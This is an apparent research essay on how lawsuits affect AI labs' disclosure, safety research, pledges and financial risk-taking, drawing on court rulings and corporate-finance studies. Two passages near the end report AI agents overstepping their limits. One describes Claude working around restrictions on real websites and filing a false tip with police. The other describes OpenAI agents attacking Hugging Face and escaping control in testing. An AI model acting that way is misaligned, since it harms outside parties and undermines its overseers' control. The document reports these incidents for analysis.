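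According to the AI Incident Database, seven families who sued in April 2026 allege that OpenAI refused to alert the police because doing so would "set a precedent" for reporting every user its staff found planning violence. The families have not yet proved this, but if it is true, fear of a wider duty to report discouraged a warning that might have saved lives.

OpenAI has since committed more firmly to reporting threats. In August 2025 it said it "may refer" imminent threats against other people to the police. After the April suits, it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. It also said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Public anger over the shooting could alone explain these steps. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September, alleges that the company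 never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI has been less willing to share what it knew about the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). A defendant usually prefers to hand over documents through discovery, where a judge can limit their use, but OpenAI may also have privacy reasons for resisting.

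Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the law should require AI companies to report violent threats. Such a law would take the decision away from managers who worry about precedents. On its own, though, it could give companies more reason not to look for threats. US law already requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. Many large platforms search anyway, so a duty to report does not always stop companies from looking.

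### The book datasets that OpenAI deleted

An OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before any authors had sued it.

OpenAI's explanation for the deletion changed. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, then refused on legal advice to say more. That June, OpenAI withdrew the statement about non-use. It later told the authors suing it that it believed attorney-client privilege covered all the reasons for the deletion.

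In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost privilege, the right to keep the legal advice secret, partly because its position kept changing. Judge Stein reversed her ruling in February 2026. His *Opinion & Order* (2026) held that OpenAI had not given up the privilege, because it had revealed no legal advice by saying that nobody used the files. He also called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and said its lawyers had been wrong to stop a witness answering questions about facts that were not privileged.

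To keep those messages private, OpenAI told the court that it would not argue that it had believed its conduct was legal, because a defendant who relies on that argument may have to reveal the advice behind the belief. This good-faith defence, if successful, can reduce damages to $200 a work. The authors must still prove wilful infringement to seek the maximum of $150,000 a work, and the lawyers' messages might have helped them do so (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*, 2025). They had already obtained some of OpenAI's emails and Slack messages about the deletion.

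Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether fear of lawsuits led it to delete the books. Both judges found too little evidence to apply the crime-fraud exception. Wang also rejected the argument that deleting files at a time of legal uncertainty amounted to spoliation, the unlawful destruction of evidence. OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete.

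A lab can get into trouble for either keeping or deleting pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI copyright cases, points out that Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for storing such books permanently. A lab could avoid both problems by removing the files from its training systems and having outside lawyers keep a sealed copy.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The dispute over Meta's research is closer to the tobacco cases, because it concerns lawyers' advice about studies of harm. The studies were about teenagers on social media, so they are only indirect evidence about Meta's AI work.

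The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer-protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, then asked for them back because they described legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams read them and refused. Her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion* of October 2025 describes Meta researchers passing on advice from Meta's lawyers. Two documents relayed advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because governments investigating the company could use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

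Other plaintiffs were already suing Meta over alleged harm to teenagers when its lawyers gave this advice. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability, so she applied the crime-fraud exception. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta called the discussions "routine, appropriate" and said that nobody had deleted research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

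Two California courts interpreted the same documents differently in January 2026. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that a federal judge found Meta had not sought to destroy evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the reasoning. Employees had discussed changing the wording of a study proposal but apparently did not change it. They changed some slides, but Meta still had the earlier versions. The judge let Meta keep its lawyers' advice private if it handed over the drafts, so the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

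A Los Angeles court agreed that the advice about editing was privileged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the court as also protecting legal advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it. Plaintiffs may tell a jury that a company did not publish a study, but they cannot see the legal advice behind that decision unless the company destroyed or concealed evidence.

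The Chamber and NetChoice, two business lobby groups, argue that Williams's approach threatens ordinary legal advice. Lawyers often warn employees against presenting a guess as the company's conclusion or writing "this is negligence" in their notes. If a court could treat such advice as misconduct, managers might stop asking lawyers how to obey the law. In July 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, but only because her ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

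The lobby groups are right that "obscuring liability" is too vague a test, since nearly all defensive legal advice might do that. But the California approach has a gap that matters more for safety, because a court that can compare two drafts of a study still cannot obtain results from a study that lawyers stopped. If a lab's lawyers discouraged research into users' emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, the lab would have no findings to hand over.

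However, a lawyer's involvement does not automatically make a conversation private. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to bar all testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, about what lawyers had told him. She said she would not protect instructions from "a lawyer with a business hat on", according to the Daily Journal.

### Whether copyright suits made labs hide their training data

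AI labs used to publish more about their training data. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed five sources and gave the size of each. It described two of them, Books1 and Books2, only as collections of books from the internet. When the writers Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June 2023, their lawyers used those sizes to estimate that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many.

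Meta also disclosed less about its training data in its Llama 2 paper than in its first LLaMA paper. In the first, published in February 2023, Meta named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, and authors cited this when they sued the company that July. Eleven days later, Meta published the Llama 2 paper, which described the new model's data only as a mix from publicly available sources. The timing suggests that the suit may have influenced this description, but Meta must have written most of the paper before the suit.

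OpenAI had already stopped publishing such details in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 did not describe the training data and gave competition and safety as the reasons. No authors had sued OpenAI by then, though programmers had sued it over code four months earlier. The report also left out the model's size and the hardware used to train it, which would interest competitors much more than copyright owners. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that training data was technology and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the model's size.

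Competition therefore probably started the decline in disclosure, and copyright suits gave labs another reason not to reverse it. The secrecy harms safety as well as authors. When outside researchers do not know what a model was trained on, they have more trouble telling whether it can reason about a dangerous subject or has memorised the test questions.

### How a safety pledge becomes evidence

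In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

Three years after the announcement, Florida is using the pledge in its case against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and quotes a researcher on the team as saying that most of this came from the oldest cluster "with the worst chips". Florida took these claims from a *New Yorker* article, and wrongly dated the pledge to 2022.

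Florida's percentages are not directly comparable with the pledge, because a lab's supply of chips can grow after it makes a promise. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and promises a fifth of those chips to safety research. If it later has a million chips and the safety team still has 20,000, the team's share is 2 per cent even though the lab has kept its promise. OpenAI closed its team after ten months, so growth in its chip supply probably does not explain the whole gap. A court would still have to establish what OpenAI promised before deciding whether it broke the promise.

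Breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive, so Florida would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI never meant to provide the computing power, or kept advertising its commitment to safety after deciding not to provide it. OpenAI could reply that few people chose ChatGPT because of a research budget. Florida mainly uses the pledge as background for its allegation that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. The practices it lists under its first legal claim concern warnings, children, safety testing and false statements about the product.

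California's attorney general did not join the eight states that sued in October but has filed a separate suit over the Hugging Face incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the platform for about two and a half days in July 2026. It alleges that OpenAI had misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and had broken its own internal policies. Work on human control could reduce this kind of liability, as it could for Iowa's count over the testing of agents.

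Labs may find it cheaper to promise less. Honest labs are mostly safe, because only false or broken pledges carry legal risk, but they can still change their minds when research fails or budgets shrink. Suppose a pledge would be worth $20 million to a lab through extra customers and easier hiring. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the lab will have to abandon the pledge and then owe $300 million, the expected cost is $30 million and the pledge isn't worth making. If publicly correcting the pledge would cut that liability to $50 million, the expected cost would fall to $5 million and the lab would make the pledge.

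The risk is greatest for specific pledges, which are the most useful to outsiders because anyone with the right records can check, for example, whether a team received 20 per cent of a lab's chips. US courts often treat vague boasts that nobody can check, such as "safety is core to our mission", as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. Lawsuits could therefore push labs to replace measurable promises with slogans. There is no direct evidence yet that the 2026 suits have had this effect.

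### Outside evaluators and reports of misbehaviour

In late 2026, AI labs revealed more in several ways even though more people were suing them, which suggests that lawsuits don't simply make labs secretive.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The investigation led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

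Five weeks later, four advocacy groups used the Philadelphia tip in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the tip and break-ins by OpenAI's agents as examples of companies losing control of their models. The groups want a court order, not damages. Even so, other labs can see that if they report their models' misbehaviour, plaintiffs may soon cite it in a complaint against them.

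Labs also get into trouble for withholding information about incidents. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of all the incidents. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Labs have less to gain from withholding this information if they expect an attorney general to ask for it.

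Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

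These arrangements expose the labs to some legal risk. Plaintiffs can subpoena documents from organisations they are not suing, and attorney-client privilege would not normally cover an evaluator who works independently of the lab's lawyers. A lab that an evaluator has warned also can't easily claim ignorance later. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted this risk, perhaps because giving evaluators access could help them win the trust of customers, investors and governments.

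Redactions can still hide a lot, but an embedded evaluator can tell the public that evidence is missing even when it cannot reveal that evidence. In November, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a concern about capability rather than lawsuits. In a separate October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR said the public version left out examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

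Outsiders' access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

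The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Neither the three nor OpenAI blames litigation, and nothing else published about the dismissals connects them to litigation. Companies have other reasons to control sensitive information, including competition and security. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreement with METR, which would make little sense if it wanted to stop all contact.

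### Legal protection for safety research

Lawmakers could encourage labs to study the dangers of their systems by shielding the results from plaintiffs. Some US courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets a company withhold confidential reviews of its own failings. But the privilege is weak. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews done before an accident. The court thought companies already had enough reason to do these reviews, because avoiding accidents also avoids lawsuits.

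That reasoning is weaker for a company that has already sold a dangerous product. In the earlier example of the $5 million test, keeping the results private made the test worth running but deprived past victims of $200 million in damages. A broad privilege would also legally protect labs that did what Brown & Williamson's lawyers attempted.

A narrower rule could protect the analysis but not the facts. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 similarly protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a lab's discussion of why an agent broke into a website, if the lab shared it with a regulator or an embedded evaluator. Plaintiffs could still obtain the logs of what the agent did. This would help most with candid investigations of failures,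 but would do little for a lab that feared disclosing the facts themselves.

The law already gives some protection to companies that fix a problem after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a product defect. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was possible if the company denies it. They can still obtain evidence of the improvement through discovery, because the rule only limits what they can show a jury.

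This protection has two gaps that matter for labs. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, and many of the injury suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. Federal courts also often let juries see the investigation that led to a repair, because they count only the repair itself as a safety improvement. A lab could be somewhat confident that a federal jury won't hear about a new safeguard, yet still worry that the jury will see the study showing why users needed it. Extending the rule to cover those studies would be a modest change, and plaintiffs would still have evidence of how the original product behaved.

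Lawmakers can also require labs to keep records, so they can't choose to stay ignorant. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Another state law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It forbids materially false statements about whether they are following those plans, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption gives honest labs less reason to avoid specific commitments.

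Labs can comply with such rules by writing as little as the law allows. A duty to keep records also does not cover research that labs never do, which is the gap the Meta rulings left open. To close it, a regulator would have to require every large developer to run specific tests, such as whether a model encourages distressed users or tries to escape its test environment. If a developer had no results, a plaintiff could then ask why.

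## Why a threatened company may chase growth or take bigger risks

A large lawsuit can affect what a company builds and how fast it grows, as well as what it writes down. If a company owes more than it owns, its owners have little reason to pay for careful work and some reason to take big risks. Its managers, who would probably lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, may prefer to make the company bigger and steadier. The best evidence is about managers, although economists have theorised mostly about owners.

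### When a company owes more than it owns

Suppose a lab has assets worth $100 billion and must pay $120 billion in damages in two years. If it sticks to safe projects, the claimants will take everything and the owners will get nothing. It could instead bet the whole company on a project with a 20 per cent chance of leaving it with $250 billion and an 80 per cent chance of leaving it with $20 billion. The bet is worth only $66 billion on average. But the owners would keep $130 billion if it succeeded, so it is worth $26 billion to them.

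The lab could also spend $5 billion on a safety project worth $8 billion, perhaps because the project would prevent accidents and win customers. The owners would gain nothing from this either, because the claimants would take the extra $3 billion.

| Plan | Lab's average value | Claimants get | Owners get | Owners get if the lab has $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 | $880 billion |
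| Safe, with the safety project | $103 billion | $103 billion | $0 | $883 billion |
| Gamble | $66 billion | $40 billion | $26 billion | $846 billion |

In the last column, the richer lab gambles only $100 billion of its money, and its claimants receive the full $120 billion whatever it does. Its owners would therefore bear the whole $34 billion average loss from the gamble and keep the whole $3 billion gain from the safety project, so they would reject the gamble and fund the project.

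Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the temptation to gamble in their 1976 article *Theory of the Firm*. Economists call it risk shifting, when a company chooses a riskier plan because its owners keep the gains while creditors or claimants bear much of the loss. The neglected safety project is an example of debt overhang, when a company refuses to make a worthwhile investment because the gain would go to its creditors or claimants. Myers set out this idea in a 1976 working paper, *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, which he published as an article in 1977.

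Myers considered a company whose only asset is the chance to make one investment. The investment costs I and would be worth V, so the company should make it whenever V is greater than I. But if the company already owes P, its shareholders gain only if V is greater than I + P. In the example, the lab's debt exceeds its assets by $20 billion, so a $5 billion project would have to be worth more than $25 billion for the owners to gain anything.

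Myers counted maintenance, training and research as investments of this kind, because a company can skip any of them. He thought it was hopeless for lenders to try to write a contract requiring the company to carry out every worthwhile project. Outsiders usually cannot observe what a project is worth, and managers who wanted to avoid one would be "appropriately pessimistic" about it. A court that tried to make an indebted lab fund worthwhile safety research would have the same problem.

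The distortion also depends on timing. If creditors can take over the company before the chance to invest has passed, they will make the investment themselves. But lawsuits take years, so a lab could neglect many projects before anyone collected damages.

But a legal claim is usually much less certain than the debt in this example. If the lab had only a 10 per cent chance of owing the $120 billion, its owners could expect $90 billion from the safe plan and $62 billion from the gamble, so they would choose the safe plan. They would prefer the gamble only if the chance of losing the case were above about 57 per cent. A small chance of a ruinous award should therefore do little to encourage gambling.

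Owners would reject the safety project at a lower risk of liability if they had to supply the $5 billion themselves. They would get $8 billion back only if the claim failed, so they would refuse if the claim had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of succeeding. A lab that depends on its investors for cash could therefore start neglecting worthwhile projects well before it was tempted to gamble.

Settling can remove both problems. If the claimants accepted $60 billion, the owners would keep $40 billion under the safe plan and get only $38 billion on average from the gamble. The claimants would also do better, receiving $60 billion for certain instead of $40 billion on average. Claimants in a single class action like *Bartz* can reach such a bargain more easily than dozens of families and nine states suing separately, because each separate claimant wants the others to give up more.

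### What companies did when a chemical turned out to cause cancer

Managers don't always do what suits the owners. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied how companies respond when a large legal threat appears suddenly. When the US government adds a chemical to its list of known or suspected carcinogens, companies whose employees already work with it learn that they may face expensive claims years later. These claims are largely for past conduct, since the workers have already been exposed. Managers also had the example of asbestos, which bankrupted at least 85 companies.

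The government's announcements make a good natural experiment because they change what a company may owe in future but barely affect its current cash flow. In their 2010 draft, Gormley and Matsa followed 2,209 companies affected by 121 newly listed chemicals and compared them with 8,373 companies in the same broad industries whose workers had no recorded contact with those chemicals. Before the announcements, the two groups were similar in size, debt, growth and cash.

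The study lacks data on which companies used which chemicals. Instead, it uses a government survey of workplaces from 1981 to 1983, and counts a company as exposed to a chemical if at least 7.5 per cent of workers in its industry had contact with it. Some companies are probably in the wrong group, which would make any real effect look smaller.

Within a few years of an announcement, the exposed companies had grown to be about 10 per cent larger than the others. Sales grew by about as much as assets, so the companies were not just buying equipment to protect their workers. Growth was greatest among companies at high risk of bankruptcy, whose assets grew 38 per cent more than those of similar companies without the exposure. Companies at low risk did not grow at all.

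About half of the growth came from buying other businesses, many of them in industries where the buyer had not operated before. Compared with the businesses that other companies bought, the targets were 39 per cent larger and had less debt, and their operating cash flow was higher by 8.3 per cent of their assets. Gormley and Matsa call them "cash cows". The exposed companies paid takeover premiums about 14 percentage points higher and paid with more of their own shares.

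Shareholders disliked these deals. The buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.35 per cent relative to the market over the three days around each announcement. Shares of buyers without the legal threat did not fall similarly.

Shareholders could have a good reason to want this kind of growth, because steady income from another business may prevent a bankruptcy that would destroy a working organisation. But if the company buys a healthy business, the people suing it may be able to collect from that business too. A lawyer told Gormley and Matsa that this is like injuring someone while driving and then winning the lottery, because the winnings would benefit the victim rather than the driver.

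Several findings suggest that the managers were protecting themselves. Companies whose rules made it hard for shareholders to replace the managers grew by about 34 per cent after the announcement. Companies with strong shareholder rights did not grow, and paid out about 46 per cent more to shareholders. Companies also grew more when their senior managers owned a lot of the shares, and so had more of their own wealth at risk, and when large investment institutions owned few of the shares.

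Among the exposed companies, those that grew fastest were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have replaced their chief executive five years later. This result is weaker, because a capable chief executive might both expand a company and keep the job. Gormley and Matsa also considered whether the threat simply made managers work harder, but the companies' profitability did not improve. The results on shareholder rights cover only 18 per cent of the companies, most of them large.

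Neither response made the chemical less dangerous. The growth left more money for workers who later became ill, while the payouts left less, as the Sacklers' withdrawals did at Purdue. Good corporate governance, meaning that managers do what shareholders want, may therefore be bad for claimants.

Tobacco companies behaved similarly. After the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, they expanded into dog food, whisky and oil exploration. Within a few years of a 1981 study of the harm from second-hand smoke, R.J. Reynolds bought Nabisco and Philip Morris bought General Foods. Jensen cited these purchases as examples of managers investing against their shareholders' interests.

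### Whether companies near bankruptcy gamble

In the carcinogen study, the companies closest to bankruptcy bought steady businesses, even though risk shifting should tempt them most. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested the theory directly using 184 American oil and gas companies. An oil company can drill near a known field or explore for a new one. About 26 per cent of the exploratory wells in the sample failed, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. Companies have to report how much they spend on each kind. A well takes only a few months to drill, so a lucky discovery could rescue a company before it went bankrupt.

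Companies with more debt explored less. In years when a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, it spent a 21.6 per cent smaller share of its drilling budget on exploration. Companies also cut back on exploration in the years before they went bankrupt.

Companies that planned to take fewer risks might have found it easier to borrow, so Gilje also looked at sharp falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. These falls hurt some companies more than others with similar starting debts, because the companies owned different mixes of oil and gas. In an earlier draft, Gilje (2015) estimated that the average chance of default rose from 3 to 44 per cent among the hardest-hit companies, and from 4 to 18 per cent among the rest. The hardest-hit companies reduced exploration relative to the rest.

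Gilje found the largest cuts in exploration among companies that owed money to banks, had to repay it soon, or had agreed to strict financial conditions in their loans. None of the banks had forbidden exploration, but a company that broke a loan condition would have had to negotiate with its bank. Jensen and Meckling also noted that a company with a reputation for gambling would pay more for capital later, so any company that expects to need more money has a reason not to gamble.

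Some threatened companies do take bigger risks. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) examined industrial companies hit by hurricanes. Those in moderate financial trouble moved money into riskier and less valuable lines of business. Those in severe trouble did not, because they had broken their loan conditions and their lenders had gained more control. Both studies suggest that the lenders' power over a company matters as much as the owners' temptation to gamble.

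People who sue a lab have much less control over it than a bank would. An author or an injured user never negotiated loan conditions with the lab and cannot stop it from spending money before the case ends. OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), so it had no lenders whose restrictions could also have protected claimants. It does have to keep raising money from investors, but they restrain it less than a bank would because they hold shares and would receive most of the gains from a successful gamble.

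A lab under financial pressure might also rush. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, found that highly indebted oil and gas companies finished projects early, especially before renegotiating their debts, even though this made the projects less valuable. A lab about to raise money might release a model before its safety team had finished testing it. No study has compared labs' release dates with their funding rounds.

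### What a shortage of money does to safety

A company can avoid gambles and still become more dangerous. To save money, an oil company may stop exploring for oil and also put off replacing a valve. Studies of airlines, workplaces and consumer products have mostly found that safety suffers when companies are short of money.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7 per cent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so better managers at some airlines are less likely to explain both the higher profits and the fewer accidents.

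The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and there was no clear link at the largest. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the safety regulator watches them more closely. A frontier lab can raise money as easily as a large airline, but it has no comparable regulator.

The relationship between financial results and safety may not be linear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. Managers may be most tempted to trim safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target. If so, managers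 at a profitable lab that has to satisfy the stock market every quarter could be more tempted than those at a lab making enormous losses.

The largest body of evidence concerns injuries at work. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government records of injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned each workplace. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by slightly more.

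Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that gave some companies more cash or took it away: a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8 to 12 per cent. Companies with more cash in the bank also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. An earlier, smaller study, however, had found that indebted companies broke fewer safety rules.

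Cohn and Wardlaw argue that managers cut safety spending because its benefits are slow to arrive and hard to measure. Serious accidents are rare, so a company can skip maintenance for years without one. Investigators partly blamed BP's cost-cutting for a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after the company decided not to replace a worn valve. By this reasoning, long-term alignment research is even easier to cut, because nobody can yet count the accidents it prevents. Companies do not generally track what they spend on workplace safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw inferred cuts from injuries. Outsiders also have trouble seeing when AI labs cut safety spending, and they have no injury records to infer it from.

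Customers can suffer too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of bankruptcy, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. They also found more recalls among companies that had large debts falling due when the financial crisis began.

Lenders who discourage risky bets may make these problems worse. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke their loan conditions and creditors pressed them to cut costs. Creditors want to be repaid, and neither a dry oil well nor a long safety programme helps with that in the short run. A lab whose creditors gained control might sell its existing models cautiously, cancel its most ambitious training runs and close its long-term safety research.

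These studies measure the effect of financial trouble, whatever its cause. A settlement that a lab can easily afford should have no such effect. A lab that reports a loss isn't necessarily in trouble either, since investors may be willing to fund it, while an airline with falling profits may find nobody willing to do so.

### Whether lawsuits explain the labs' pursuit of revenue

Anthropic's governance resembles that of the companies that grew most in the carcinogen study. Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of share, so outside shareholders have little power to replace them. The founders also have much of their wealth in the company. But Anthropic's finances are strong, and the companies in the study with strong finances did not grow in response to the legal threat.

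The labs' purchases don't fit the pattern either. In 2025 OpenAI bought io, a hardware company founded by the designer Jony Ive, in a deal that valued it at about $6.5 billion, and Anthropic bought Bun, which makes a tool for programmers. Io had not released a product, and Bun had no revenue. Managers who wanted protection from lawsuits would have looked for steadier, more profitable businesses.

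Computing costs explain the labs' interest in revenue much better than legal liabilities do. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in slightly less in a year than the $69.8 billion that its computing contracts and other commitments require within a year. It can draw on savings, but not for long without more sales. The last $450 million of the *Bartz* settlement is less than 1 per cent of the $69.8 billion. Even if the music publishers revived their dismissed suit and won the full $3 billion, the damages would be only about 4 per cent.

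Legal liability also seems a poor explanation for AI labs' decisions about advertising. Sam Altman called adverts a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, but the company began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. By then it was facing many lawsuits but had not lost a large one, and it expected to use up tens of billions of dollars that year. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would not carry adverts, although it had agreed to the largest copyright settlement in US history five months earlier. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI has to pay for computing for hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT free, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

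Lawsuits seem to have delayed OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing instead of prompting them. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, a few weeks after Musk lost the case that had threatened to block the listing. Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* notes that Anthropic had announced its own filing a week earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* presented the listing as a way to raise more cash as competition in AI intensified. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had not decided when to list. That would be odd if the company urgently needed money for a legal bill.

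In their own accounts, the companies also put more weight on computing and competition than on legal liability. Kahn reported that Anthropic links its need for rapid growth to its computing contracts. Mowshowitz adds that the company plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In a document given to investors in early 2026, OpenAI did list lawsuits as a risk, including Musk's claims and at least 14 suits by ChatGPT users and their families. But Fahrutdinov, summarising a CNBC report on the document for the news site Oninvest, describes them as one of several risks, alongside OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, its heavy capital spending and the supply of chips. These accounts are only modest evidence, because companies choose what to tell investors and no lab would want to say that it was chasing sales to pay damages.

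Lawsuits could still matter if computing commitments brought a lab close to the point where its owners would prefer to gamble. Suppose the lab with $100 billion owes its computing suppliers $55 billion. Its owners would get $45 billion from the safe plan and $39 billion from the gamble, so they would play safe. A $10 billion judgment would make up less than a sixth of the lab's new total debt, but it would reduce these amounts to $35 billion and $37 billion, and the owners would then prefer to gamble.

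Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in that position in December 2026, because investors valued each of them at far more than any likely judgment. But those valuations could fall quickly if customers bought less AI, and the companies would still have their computing contracts and lawsuits.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

*Bartz* could be used to test whether legal liability makes a company pursue revenue harder. When Judge Alsup certified the class action in July 2025, he greatly increased what Anthropic might owe for past downloads without changing its right to train on books it had bought. Similarly, the carcinogen announcements raised future claims but did not affect current business. If liability has this effect, Anthropic should have raised prices, launched products or hired salespeople faster than OpenAI and Google in the following weeks.

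The public figures are too coarse to check this properly. Anthropic has said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, so most of that growth probably came before the class action could have affected it. Monthly figures for each lab's prices, product launches and hiring would allow a better comparison.

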